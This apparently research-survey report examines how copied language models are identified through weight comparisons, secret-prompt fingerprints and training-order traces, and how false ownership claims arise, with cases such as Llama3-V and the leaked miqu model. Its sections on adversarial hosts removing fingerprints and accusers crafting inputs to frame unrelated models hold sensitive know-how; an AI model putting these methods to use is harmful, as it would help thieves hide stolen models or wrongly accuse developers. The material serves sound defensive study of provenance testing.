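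The best control is a model that shares everything with the suspect except the alleged copying. Zhu and colleagues made one by training two models with the same architecture and data, but different random starting weights and data order. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, and one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what we would expect by chance. They stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 2's training, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether fully trained models become more alike. This limitation matters for the shuffle-resistant test, but not for the tests with a mathematical guarantee.

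None of Tang and colleagues' unrelated pairs had the same architecture, data and recipe. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two models that have the same architecture but different training data, and REEF gave both low scores. Sharing an architecture was therefore not enough to produce a high score in these cases, but similar training data might still do so.

Models with known origins can also serve as controls. Cisco and its research partner VAIL studied Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia says it built from Qwen's weights and others from Llama's or its own. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue of 184 models but 20.9% of the closest matches to Qwen-based Nemotrons. That share was smaller for Nemotrons built from Nvidia's own weights and smallest for those built from Llama's.

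The order is right, which is good evidence that weights retain some trace of their origin. But nearly four in five of the closest matches to Qwen-based models were not Qwen models, so one close match would be weak evidence of a particular model's ancestry. Cisco itself treats such similarity as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

### Tests against deliberate disguise

Most results so far come from models that their developers changed for ordinary reasons, but a copier who expects an investigation can choose changes to defeat it. Tong and colleagues argue that testing for ancestry after fine-tuning is comparatively easy and may create a false sense of safety.

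Rearranging the weights is the easiest way to disguise a copied model, but newer methods are good at detecting the match. When Tang and colleagues reordered several parts of two models at once, plain cosine similarity fell below 0.1, while HuRef, REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP all scored above 0.99. Zhang and colleagues had reported that reordering Llama 2 reduced HuRef's score to 0.19, but the products HuRef compares are designed so that reordering should not affect them, so they may have applied it incorrectly. However, Zhu and colleagues found other changes that preserve a model's output and evade HuRef but not their own shuffle-resistant test.

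Retraining part of the model is a stronger attack. Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden units in one layer of Vicuna, a model derived from Llama 2, with a wider set trained from scratch to imitate the originals. They did this separately for each of Vicuna's 32 layers, and every retrained layer still matched its counterpart in Llama 2, with a test value of 10⁻²⁶ or less. They call this attacker only "strong-ish", and someone with a bigger budget could retrain many layers together.

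An attacker can also fine-tune a model to lower its similarity score. Zeng and colleagues found that pushing the raw weights away from their original direction quickly damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to evade REEF made it unusable.

TrFP's results were more mixed. Tang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the method but not the owner's secret prompts. Similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible score, on the attacker's own prompts but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the secret ones. The strongest attacks also seriously damaged the model. TrFP therefore depends on secrecy much as SPRINT does for images, and it has the same drawback when used as evidence in court.

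These experiments involved few models, and in most of them researchers were attacking their own method. No one has yet tested white-box methods against adaptive attackers as broadly and independently as Nasery and colleagues tested query-based methods. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* leaves adversarial fine-tuning for future work. A high score from a well-controlled test can therefore be strong evidence of copying, but a low score doesn't rule out copying by a developer who had the time and money to disguise it.

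## Can a stolen model be identified through queries alone?

If a company copies a model, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, the original owner can only send prompts and read the replies. To show that the service runs a copy, the owner needs prompts that draw a particular reply from the copied model but almost never from an unrelated one.

An owner can insert a fingerprint before releasing the model. If the model is already public, the owner can still look for an intrinsic fingerprint by searching for prompts that happen to produce an unusual reply.

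### Secret prompts and trained replies

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method for inserting a fingerprint into a text generator. The owner fine-tunes the model to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each prompt is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training data also includes 50 ordinary examples, and fine-tuning takes less than a minute for a model with 13 billion parameters.

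The fingerprint has to survive any fine-tuning by the copier. In a version that requires access to the suspect's weights, every trained reply survived in all 11 models tested. In the version that needs only queries, the fine-tuned models gave the trained reply to between 32% and 78% of the secret prompts. Rewording the prompts as a conversation helped a lot. In a further test, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models gave the trained reply every time, and the twelfth gave it 75% of the time. But two of the 12 also gave it to many prompts that only resembled the secret ones, in one case 36% of the time.

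A host can easily spot a prompt full of random characters. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore use natural-looking questions in a method called Perinucleus. The reply must be unusual enough to identify the model, but plausible enough that learning it does little damage. The owner chooses it in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the question and rank the possible next tokens by probability.
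2. Skip the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability.
3. Pick one of the next three tokens at random, and train the model to give it as the reply.

Because the owner picks secretly among three candidates, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching each fingerprint. Suppose the owner tests *M* fingerprints, each chosen from *k* candidates, and claims ownership if more than *m* match. The false positive rate is then at most:

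exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With three candidates, ten fingerprints and a threshold of six matches, the upper limit on the chance of falsely identifying an unrelated model as stolen is about 24%, which is far too high. With 100 fingerprints and a threshold of 60, the limit is below one in a million. The owner doesn't need a sample of unrelated models to calculate it, because the randomness comes from the owner's own choices.

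Researchers inserted 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. Earlier methods that used natural questions could insert only a few hundred. A large supply is useful because proving a match in public may require the owner to reveal the prompt, which other hosts can then block. The researchers assume that, in the worst case, each fingerprint works only once.

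A large supply of fingerprints also helps against collusion, in which several licensees compare their copies to find the fingerprints. The owner can put each fingerprint into about 24% of the copies, chosen at random. With 2,048 fingerprints, any three copies would share about 29, which the colluders couldn't find by comparing those copies. An uninvolved licensee's copy would contain only about seven of those 29. In simulations with 2,048 copies, this design nearly always identified at least one of three colluders. More colluders would require many more fingerprints, but each extra model also adds to the colluders' running costs.

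### Using quirks the model already has

According to Nasery and colleagues, ProFLingo searches for a string of text that makes a model answer a common-knowledge question wrongly, such as by saying that the sun rises in the north. An unrelated model should still answer correctly. The owner doesn't change the model, so the fingerprint can't make it worse.

LLMPrint, from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, relies on much smaller quirks. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with 20 tokens that a search program has chosen to make the model slightly more likely to say one word than another, such as one fruit rather than another. The small margin makes the preference specific to that model. The owner prepares 300 such prompts, records which word is more likely for each, and calculates how often the suspect has the same preference:

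*A* = number of matching preferences / 300

The suspect counts as a derived model if its score *A* is at least μ + 1.64σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of 13 unrelated models. If unrelated models' scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of them would exceed this threshold.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 693 fine-tuned or quantised versions of five models. Using only text replies, it identified between 81% and 98% of derived models, depending on the original model and the type of change. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models, while TRAP, an older method, wrongly flagged at least half. LLMPrint also identified 64 of 70 merged models.

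The unrelated models in each test were all versions of the other four originals, so the low false positive rate was measured on only a few separate families. The text-only test takes 30,000 queries, 100 for each prompt. When the researchers doubled that number in one experiment, the false positive rate rose to 9.3%.

### Five criteria and how they conflict

Nasery and colleagues list five standard criteria for a good fingerprint:

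- **Harmlessness:** the model does its ordinary work as well as before.
- **Effectiveness:** the owner can find the fingerprint in the fingerprinted model.
- **Reliability:** unrelated models don't match.
- **Robustness:** the fingerprint survives changes to the weights, to the way the service presents the prompt and to the way the model chooses its words.
- **Stealth:** the host can't distinguish fingerprint queries from ordinary ones.

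Improving one property of a fingerprinting method often makes another worse. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints into a model, protecting its general abilities during training raised its benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but reduced the share of fingerprints that survived later fine-tuning from 97% to 77%.

The owner faces a similar conflict when choosing how to compare replies. Suppose the trained reply is "Based on my fingerprint, the message is: hedgehog". A strict test requires the suspect's reply to begin with exactly those words. A more lenient test allows them anywhere in the reply, and the most lenient checks only for "hedgehog". If the service adds a greeting to every reply, the strict test fails but the lenient ones still work. However, the most lenient test also flags an unrelated model that happens to mention a hedgehog.

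Small increases in the rate of accidental matches can cause many more false accusations. Suppose an owner tests 16 prompts and claims ownership after at least four matches. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each prompt, and the matches are independent, the owner will wrongly accuse about one unrelated model in 60,000. If lenient matching raises that chance to 10%, the owner will wrongly accuse about one in 15.

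The owner could require more matches to compensate, but then a few missing replies would hide a genuine copy. Lenient matching therefore works best when unrelated models almost never give the chosen answer.

### Ten schemes against a determined host

To study adversarial robustness, Nasery and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, including Perinucleus, which several of them had helped design. The attacker is the model's host, who has the weights and lacks only the owner's secret random choices. The host wants to avoid detection while still giving paying customers useful answers.

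They found four weaknesses, each shared by several schemes:

- The owner looks for particular wording in the reply.
- The model is unusually confident when it gives a trained reply.
- The prompts don't look like anything a customer would write.
- The replies share a statistical pattern that also appears in the model's ordinary answers.

The table shows the share of fingerprint prompts that no longer identified the model after the best attack. Usefulness is the average score on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics, science and trivia. The losses were measured in more detailed tests, in which some attacks were slightly less successful.

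| Scheme | Type | Prompts that failed | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Inserted | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain&Hash | Inserted | 100% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Inserted | 100% | Under 5% |
| ImF | Inserted | 100% | 5–10% |
| FPEdit | Inserted | 100% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Inserted | 94% | Very small |
| MergePrint | Inserted, with searched prompts | 100% | Very small |
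| RoFL | Intrinsic | 100% | Very small |
| ProFLingo | Intrinsic | 100% | Very small |
| Domain-specific watermark | Inserted | 65% | 8% |

The attacks fully bypass only eight of the ten schemes, although the paper's abstract claims they bypass all ten "completely". Even for some of those eight, the attacks did less well in the detailed tests when the owner used lenient matching, defeating 95% of Chain&Hash prompts and about 90% of FPEdit prompts.

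EditMF did better still on one Llama model, where only about 70% of its prompts failed. It adds invented facts to a model, such as the name of the main character in a novel that doesn't exist. The owner can then ask about the character in several ways and accept any reply that contains the name. EditMF therefore depends less on exact wording than most of the other schemes.

These percentages count failed prompts, not models that escaped detection. An owner can combine evidence from many prompts, so a 65% failure rate is much less serious than it sounds. In the test of the watermark-based scheme, about 35% of replies still had a *p*-value below 0.01, compared with the 1% expected from an unrelated model. If the replies were independent, an unrelated model would almost never produce 35 such results in 100. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries could strengthen the owner's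 case, but add that a host who worked out the watermarked topic could refuse to answer questions about it. Repeating the test wouldn't help with the schemes that failed every time.

For most of the schemes, the host could evade detection with little loss of usefulness on average. Short factual answers suffered more than other tasks, so a host that mainly answers factual questions might lose more usefulness than the table shows.

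Some of the weaknesses are hard to fix. For example, an owner could make the model less confident in its secret replies by training it less intensively, but it would then be more likely to forget them during ordinary fine-tuning.

The study assumes that the host can't run another model of the same quality, since a host who could would have little reason to copy this one. This is reasonable for the best models, but many hosts have access to several fairly good ones. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a host with several models can combine their answers to hide inserted fingerprints. The study's assumption may therefore make fingerprints look safer than they are.

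Nasery and colleagues recommend that fingerprint designers use prompts that look like ordinary questions, and replies that don't stand out in the model's output probabilities. They advise against relying on exact memorised wording. They also recommend making each fingerprint independent of the others, so that discovering one doesn't help a host find the rest.

### How much does the attacker know?

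LLMPrint was not among the ten schemes, but Hu and colleagues tested it against attackers themselves. They used versions of Llama 3 8B that LLMPrint had correctly recognised, and varied what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knows | Models still recognised |
|---|---|
| The general method | 96.7% |
| The method, the search settings and the opening instruction | 16.7% |
| Everything, including the prompts and word pairs | 0% |

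The middle case is the closest of the three to the scenario Nasery and colleagues used, where only the random choices are secret. Hu and colleagues call it unrealistically favourable to the attacker, but it is plausible in practice because the paper and its public code include the default settings and opening instruction. An owner who used them unchanged would be in roughly the position where LLMPrint missed five out of six copies. The 96.7% figure applies only if the owner chooses different settings and keeps them secret.

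LLMPrint did better than the older intrinsic schemes against hosts that block strange-looking prompts. One such filter let through 81% of LLMPrint's prompts, and those still identified 92% of the fine-tuned copies. However, the researchers had set the filter to accept 99.9% of ordinary exam questions, and a host willing to reject more ordinary prompts could presumably block more of LLMPrint's as well.

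### Newer designs

The watermark-based scheme held up best against Nasery and colleagues' attacks, but it may harm the model more than its designers realised. It trains a model to watermark its answers on a particular topic or in a particular language. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a version that marks answers in French. The model's accuracy on a French benchmark fell only slightly, from 64% to 61%, but GPT-5's average rating of its creative writing in French fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10.

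Their solution is a much fainter watermark, which can work because an owner testing a suspected copy can combine 1,000 replies, while an ordinary text watermark has to be detectable in a single passage. Suppose that 25% of tokens are on the favoured list and the watermark raises their share of the text by one percentage point. By the usual text-watermark formula, a 200-token reply would give a test statistic of only about 0.3, which is no evidence of a watermark. Combining 1,000 such replies would give about 10, far above the researchers' threshold of 4.

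Hwang and colleagues therefore favour a token only when the original model already assigns it almost as high a probability as its first choice. With two of their better settings, the perplexity of the model's French text (how unpredictable it is to another language model) was only 2% to 4% higher than the original model's. The original watermark had raised it about sixfold. The new watermark can remain detectable after fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, but the main tests didn't include a host who was trying to discover and remove it.

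Other designs from 2026 also use natural questions and combine evidence from many answers:

- *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions according to private templates, then tests how often those templates appear.
- *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reconstructs an owner's signature from the meaning of many replies, so the loss of a few shouldn't matter.
- *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and limits the possible answers to each question, which avoids disputes over wording. It notes that unrelated models can give the same answers because they share public knowledge, so the owner must also choose questions that separate the protected model from others.

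These ideas address real weaknesses, but nobody seems to have tested them independently against attackers as well informed as those in Nasery and colleagues' study. When designers compare their schemes with rivals, they tend to test ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. For example, *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased Chain&Hash fingerprints and made Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable, while ProFLingo was more resilient. Yet ProFLingo was among the schemes that failed completely against a deliberate attack.

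Some newer work still relies on older assumptions. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers a host that alters the model and blocks unusual prompts, but assumes the host doesn't know what kind of fingerprint the model contains. The owner also checks whether the reply begins with the expected text, a strict form of matching that Nasery and colleagues found easiest to defeat.

A provider may also want to create a false match, as the dishonest relays described earlier do. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) found that such a provider could fool four query-based tests across three model families.

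### Traces of the order of training

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that works without secret prompts. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models tend to remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. A copied model should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in the original's training.

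The owner measures the probability that the suspect assigns to each of many training passages. If *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of passage *x*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ is its position in the training order, the test statistic is:

*r* = rank correlation between log *P*(*x*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ

If the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run, its probabilities can't depend on the random order, so any correlation between the two is due to chance. This gives an exact *p*-value whatever the training data contained. The test that shuffles a model's hidden units uses the same logic, but this one doesn't need the suspect's weights.

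The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs a lot of passages. With 100,000 passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.003. A correlation of 0.02, more than six times as large, would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. The owner can also reduce the noise by subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities, since some passages are easier for any model to predict.

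The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training data. All but six gave *p*-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Among the Pythia models, the four weakest results all came from the smallest size tested. Three of those four models escaped clear detection but had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The trace can also survive extensive further training. One OLMo model still gave a *p*-value below 10⁻⁴ after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, though the test used 256 million tokens of queries. The researchers also found an apparent labelling mistake. A Pythia model often used in research, supposedly trained on data without duplicates, showed no trace of that data's order but matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

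The test works best when the service reveals token probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues also got low *p*-values by estimating them from text replies, which would make the test usable on more commercial services.

A related test needs only text that the suspect model has already produced. The owner retrains the last part of the original model several times with the data in different orders, then checks whether the text is unusually likely under the original compared with the retrained versions. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median *p*-value was about 0.001, but results varied widely because there were only two retrained models for comparison. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and in experiments with very small models the test lost its power after moderate fine-tuning.

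Unlike secret prompts, the training-order test remains usable after the owner explains it publicly. It also controls false positives better than methods that compare how similarly two models behave. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own derivative.

However, the test requires the owner to have kept a record of the training order, and an outside expert would need at least part of that record to check the result. Companies reluctant to disclose their training data could reveal only the order of some public documents, such as Wikipedia articles. The suspect models in these experiments were ordinary public models, so it isn't clear how well the test would work if the host of a stolen copy tried to defeat it.

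## Can someone falsely claim another developer's model?

The tests described so far mostly assume that the accuser is honest, but a developer could falsely claim a rival's model to demand a licence fee or damage the rival's reputation.

Query-based tests can make false claims easy, because the person making the claim usually supplies both the secret prompts and the replies that count as a match. That person can choose inputs that unrelated models answer alike. Nobody would believe that a model was copied because it names Paris as the capital of France, but published false claims use inputs that unrelated models answer alike for less obvious reasons.

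### Ten secret prompts

Suppose an owner tests a suspect with ten secret prompts and claims ownership after at least three matches. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each prompt, and the matches are independent, the probabilities are:

- No matches: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904382
- One match: 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.091352
- Two matches: 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.004152
- Three or more: 1 − 0.999886 ≈ 0.000114

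The owner would wrongly accuse an unrelated model about once in 9,000 trials.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, do a similar calculation for their own scheme, which requires only two matches out of ten. They assume that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on each prompt, so about one in 22,000 unrelated models would be falsely accused. If the true chance were 1%, about one in 230 would be.

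These calculations assume that each prompt matches independently, but prompts often have something in common. For example, the ten garbled prompts in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* all have the same expected reply. Suppose that 1% of unrelated models always gave that reply to garbled text and the rest never did. Each prompt would still match 1% of the time on average, but any model that matched one would match all ten. The rate of false accusations would be one in 100, almost 90 times the calculated rate.

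The one-in-9,000 figure does not apply to a dishonest accuser, who can look for prompts that unrelated models tend to answer alike. Such prompts raise the chance of each match and make the matches depend on one another. If that chance rose to 70%, an unrelated model would reach three matches 99.8% of the time, even if the matches were still independent.

### False claims against image classifiers

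*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 ownership tests for image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Eleven insert a mark and five use an intrinsic fingerprint. All 16 run the suspect model on a set of test inputs, and most count how often it gives the expected wrong label.

An honest owner wants pictures that only their model and its copies mislabel in a particular way. A dishonest owner can use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Other classifiers trained on similar data often mislabel these pictures too, so a model that wasn't copied can look like a copy.

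The researchers made the accuser's task harder than most real tests would. The accuser had to register the pictures before the suspect model existed, and knew only what kind of data it would be trained on.

The table shows results from five tests in which the two models had different designs and training data. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, and Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that analyses faces. The medium threshold is an average of the scores of independent models and real copies, while the strict threshold is the lowest score of any real copy. All figures are percentages of test pictures.

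| What the test uses | CIFAR-10: medium / strict threshold | CIFAR-10: innocent model | Amazon: medium / strict threshold | Amazon's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual pictures with wrong labels | 29 / 48 | 94 | 42 / 59 | 68 |
| Marks tied to ordinary features | 33 / 64 | 69 | 3 / 2 | 68 |
| Marked pictures that look ordinary | 62 / 100 | 94 | 56 / 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers given to some customers | 39 / 76 | 69 | 26 / 45 | 68 |
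| Adversarial examples meant to match only copies | 58 / 87 | 94 | 29 / 36 | 68 |

Every false claim passed the medium threshold. According to the paper's text, only one test ever resisted a false claim at the strict threshold, but its figures show two on CIFAR-10: the one with ordinary-looking pictures and the one with wrong answers for customers. Against Amazon's model, every false claim passed both thresholds.

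Some of these successes mean less than others. The test that ties marks to ordinary features gave independent face models a score of 3.7% and real copies only 2.0%, so it was already useless for faces. A sixth test, which looks for signs that the suspect was trained on the owner's data, also scored independent models higher than real copies on CIFAR-10, even without an attack.

Preparing a false claim took roughly two to three hours on a single graphics processor, including the time to train extra models. A developer could also falsely claim a model better than any they had built. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could pass every medium threshold against a model that was 86% accurate.

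The experiments covered classifiers with at most ten labels, and the accuser had data similar to the suspect's. Liu and colleagues caution that false claims may be harder to make against models trained on rare or private data.

### Tying the fingerprint to a fixed target

Other tests compare how two models respond in general, rather than looking for particular wrong answers. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used three of these tests, ModelDiff, Zest and SAC, to make false ownership claims. The claims relied on pictures so easy that unrelated classifiers all label them correctly with high confidence. The table shows average distances from the accuser's model, where a lower number means greater similarity.

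| Test | Pictures | Innocent models before the attack | Innocent models after the attack | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | Dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff | Flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest | Dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest | Flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC | Dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC | Flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

The result for ModelDiff is convincing because innocent models ended up closer to the accuser's model than real copies were. With Zest, real copies were still closer on average than innocent models, so a stricter threshold might have separated the two. The attack hardly changed SAC's distances, and even before it, SAC could barely distinguish innocent models from copies of the dog classifiers. The comparison also uses averages, so we can't tell how many innocent models a judge would have ruled to be copies.

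Shao and colleagues attribute the problem to these tests accepting any shared response as evidence. In their alternative, the developer chooses a 256-bit target pattern, such as a tiny black-and-white logo, and searches for test pictures that make the model's responses reproduce it. The developer then registers the model, the pictures and the target with a trusted third party, which records the date. A suspect model matches if at most 80 of the 256 bits from its responses differ from the target. If an unrelated model's bits were random, the chance of an accidental match, calculated as for perceptual hashes, would be less than one in a billion.

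In tests with four original models, the method recognised all 48 copies and derived models. It made no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent models, while the five older query-based methods had false match rates of 4% to 40% without any attack. But the 144 comparisons reuse the same 48 models, so they can't rule out a false positive rate of 2% or somewhat higher.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to test pictures chosen at random, but a dishonest accuser would pick them deliberately. The researchers therefore simulated an accuser who used independent models to search for pictures that would make other innocent models produce the target. The innocent models' error rates hardly changed, and all stayed above the threshold. This makes sense because unrelated models are likely to agree on an easy picture but not on an arbitrary logo.

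This is encouraging, but the researchers were attacking their own method and have not formally proved that it resists false claims. When the suspect model reveals only its top label, innocent models are also closer to the threshold of about 32% of bits wrong. They got 37% to 40% wrong on average, compared with at least 50% in the main tests. A small trial on two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, showed that the method could recognise them, but did not show that it could resist false claims. The researchers don't know whether it would work for models with random outputs, such as diffusion models.

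### Choosing inputs for a weight comparison

Access to both models' weights doesn't always prevent a false claim, because some weight-based tests also need inputs. HuRef, for example, compares products of weight matrices for selected tokens. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) searched for inputs that would make HuRef wrongly identify Qwen1.5-7B as a relative of Llama 2 7B. The similarity of the two models' fingerprints rose from 28% to 95%, and the dog pictures that HuRef generates from the fingerprints also began to look alike.

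An accuser who uses REEF, which compares activations, may not even need a search. The same researchers compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models on five public collections of text. One model, Pythia, scored 0.23 on one collection and 0.68 on another, so an accuser could report only the higher score. The choice of text may also help explain why REEF's original study found much lower scores for unrelated models than later research did.

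SELF uses only the model weights, so an accuser can't choose the inputs. It correctly classified 99.6% of comparisons on a benchmark of 65 models, though the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on that benchmark.

### What each safeguard contributes

Dated registration prevents an accuser from designing a test around a model that already exists. Without it, the accuser can query the suspect model and create inputs that match it but no other independent model, according to Liu and colleagues. But even with registration, an accuser can still prepare inputs that will match many future models, which is how the false claims against image classifiers worked.

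Registering a model does not prevent false claims if the claimant can decide later what counts as a match. *From Bits to Beliefs* gives an example from its own scheme, in which each answer to a two-choice question represents a 0 or a 1. Suppose the claimant's signature begins 1, 0, 1, and the suspect model answers "tea", "north" and "red". A claimant who could assign the labels afterwards would declare that "tea" means 1, "north" means 0 and "red" means 1. Assigning labels this way would make any model appear to carry the signature.

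To guard against false claims, the owner can commit to the complete test before release by publishing a dated cryptographic hash of it, combined with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents. If the owner later changes even one label, the hash won't match. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which concerns models that analyse networks, recommends committing to the inputs, the secret key, the threshold and the method for setting it. Claimants should also commit to how they will combine several tests, so that they can't run many and report only the best result.

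The training-order test for language models needs a similar commitment, because its exact *p*-value is valid only if the owner's record of the order is genuine. Without one, a claimant could invent an order that fits the suspect model's probabilities.

Russinovich and colleagues also limit the owner's choices by using a cryptographic hash of all the questions to select each reply from a list of 256. This prevents the owner from choosing replies that models often give. The owner still chooses the questions, so a dated commitment remains useful.

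A third party can also choose the test inputs, as *iSeal* (2025) proposes for language models. This directly addresses the main weakness, but the work required depends on the type of fingerprint. With an intrinsic fingerprint, the third party can usually wait until a dispute arises to choose the inputs. With an inserted one, Liu and colleagues point out that the third party must supply inputs for every model before its release, even though most models will never be disputed.

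Checking the accuser's inputs is difficult because a cryptographic proof can show that the accuser followed a procedure, but not that they chose the initial pictures honestly. For intrinsic fingerprints, the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

A more practical check is to run the accuser's test on several independently trained models. If they also match, the judge should reject the claim. This check can expose inputs that match almost any model, while dated registration prevents the accuser from tailoring inputs to the suspect, so the two safeguards work best together. Judges should keep their comparison models private, because an accuser who could study them might find inputs that match other innocent models but not the comparison models. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting how many disputes an accuser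 can bring, or charging for them.

Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one experiment, this reduced the share of false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The remaining 32.5% would still have passed the most lenient medium threshold for CIFAR-10, which was 29%.

### Two marks in one model

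Sometimes two parties can both correctly claim that a model carries their mark. Suppose company A releases a marked model, company B fine-tunes it and adds another mark, and company C copies B's version. Both A and B can find their marks in C's model.

Adding a new fingerprint to a model doesn't necessarily erase the older one. *iSeal* reports that its original fingerprint remained detectable in four language models after the researchers added five more fingerprints. A match therefore can't show who fingerprinted the model first.

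Russinovich and colleagues would settle the question by testing the earliest public version of each model. If A's mark appears in B's release but B's mark doesn't appear in A's, then A's model came first. This works only if those versions are still available and everyone agrees on when they were released.

A dishonest party can also create a match after the fact. One version of Instructional Fingerprinting uses an adapter, a small add-on that the owner keeps private and attaches to the suspect model for the test. An accuser could train a new adapter that makes another developer's model give the expected reply, then blame any differences between the two models on later fine-tuning.

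The paper therefore proposes that publishers register their secret prompts and adapter with a trusted third party when they release a model. Users should treat claims from unregistered publishers as forged. An accuser could still train a new adapter for a rival's model, but it would almost certainly differ from the registered one. The third party would also have to reject prompts so generic that many models might give the expected reply.

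Shao and colleagues acknowledge that setting up a fair and transparent registry may be harder than the test itself. No suitable registry existed when they wrote their paper, though they thought an intellectual property office or AI regulator could run one. A leaked adapter could also help a thief guess the secret prompts. They suggest publishing part of the adapter and keeping the rest private, so that neither part alone is enough to find the prompts.

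Registries also need a rule for when two valid claims conflict. Shao and colleagues would reject the fingerprint with the later date. But a registration date doesn't establish who made a model, so this rule could favour someone who registered another developer's unregistered model. It would also dismiss B's claim against C, even though C copied B's work.

*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* recommends a more cautious rule, under which the auditor declares the result inconclusive and assigns ownership to nobody if more than one claim passes or if the test conflicts with other evidence of the model's origin. A and B would then need other evidence, such as release records and licences, to establish what each contributed.

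## What have fingerprints established in real disputes?

Researchers who test fingerprints know which models are copies, but in a real dispute, often only the accused developer knows for certain. Accusers therefore usually combine technical tests with other evidence, such as source code, account records or an admission.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it rivalled much larger commercial models and had cost less than $500 to train. Users soon alleged it was a disguised copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had published shortly before.

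Llama3-V and MiniCPM had almost the same code and configuration files, with some names changed, and Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's software once someone renamed them. This showed Llama3-V's developers had borrowed the design, but two models can share a design without sharing weights. The accusers also reported that Llama3-V behaved like MiniCPM with a little random noise added to its weights.

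The most persuasive evidence was that Llama3-V could read Chinese characters on bamboo slips from the Warring States period, and made many of the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read them using images that team members had scanned and labelled themselves and never published.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two good models will agree whenever both are right. If a model were equally likely to mistake each character for any of ten others, two independent models that both misread the same 20 characters would give the same wrong answer for only about two of them. An innocent explanation was also unlikely because the images were unpublished, so the Llama3-V team had no obvious way to train on them.

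The developers first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer and had started work before its release. Two of them then apologised publicly and said that the third had written the code, and the team withdrew the model. The bamboo slips had acted as an unplanned intrinsic fingerprint, but because of the apology, nobody had to settle how many shared mistakes amount to proof.

### The leaked miqu model

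In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it suspected that it came from the French company Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format and its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the company offered only as an online service.

This was weak evidence. Anyone can adopt a prompt format, and a model trained on Mistral's outputs might also have written like Mistral Medium.

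Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the matter within days. He said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Mistral left the files online, and Mensch jokingly suggested on the download page that the uploader consider giving credit.

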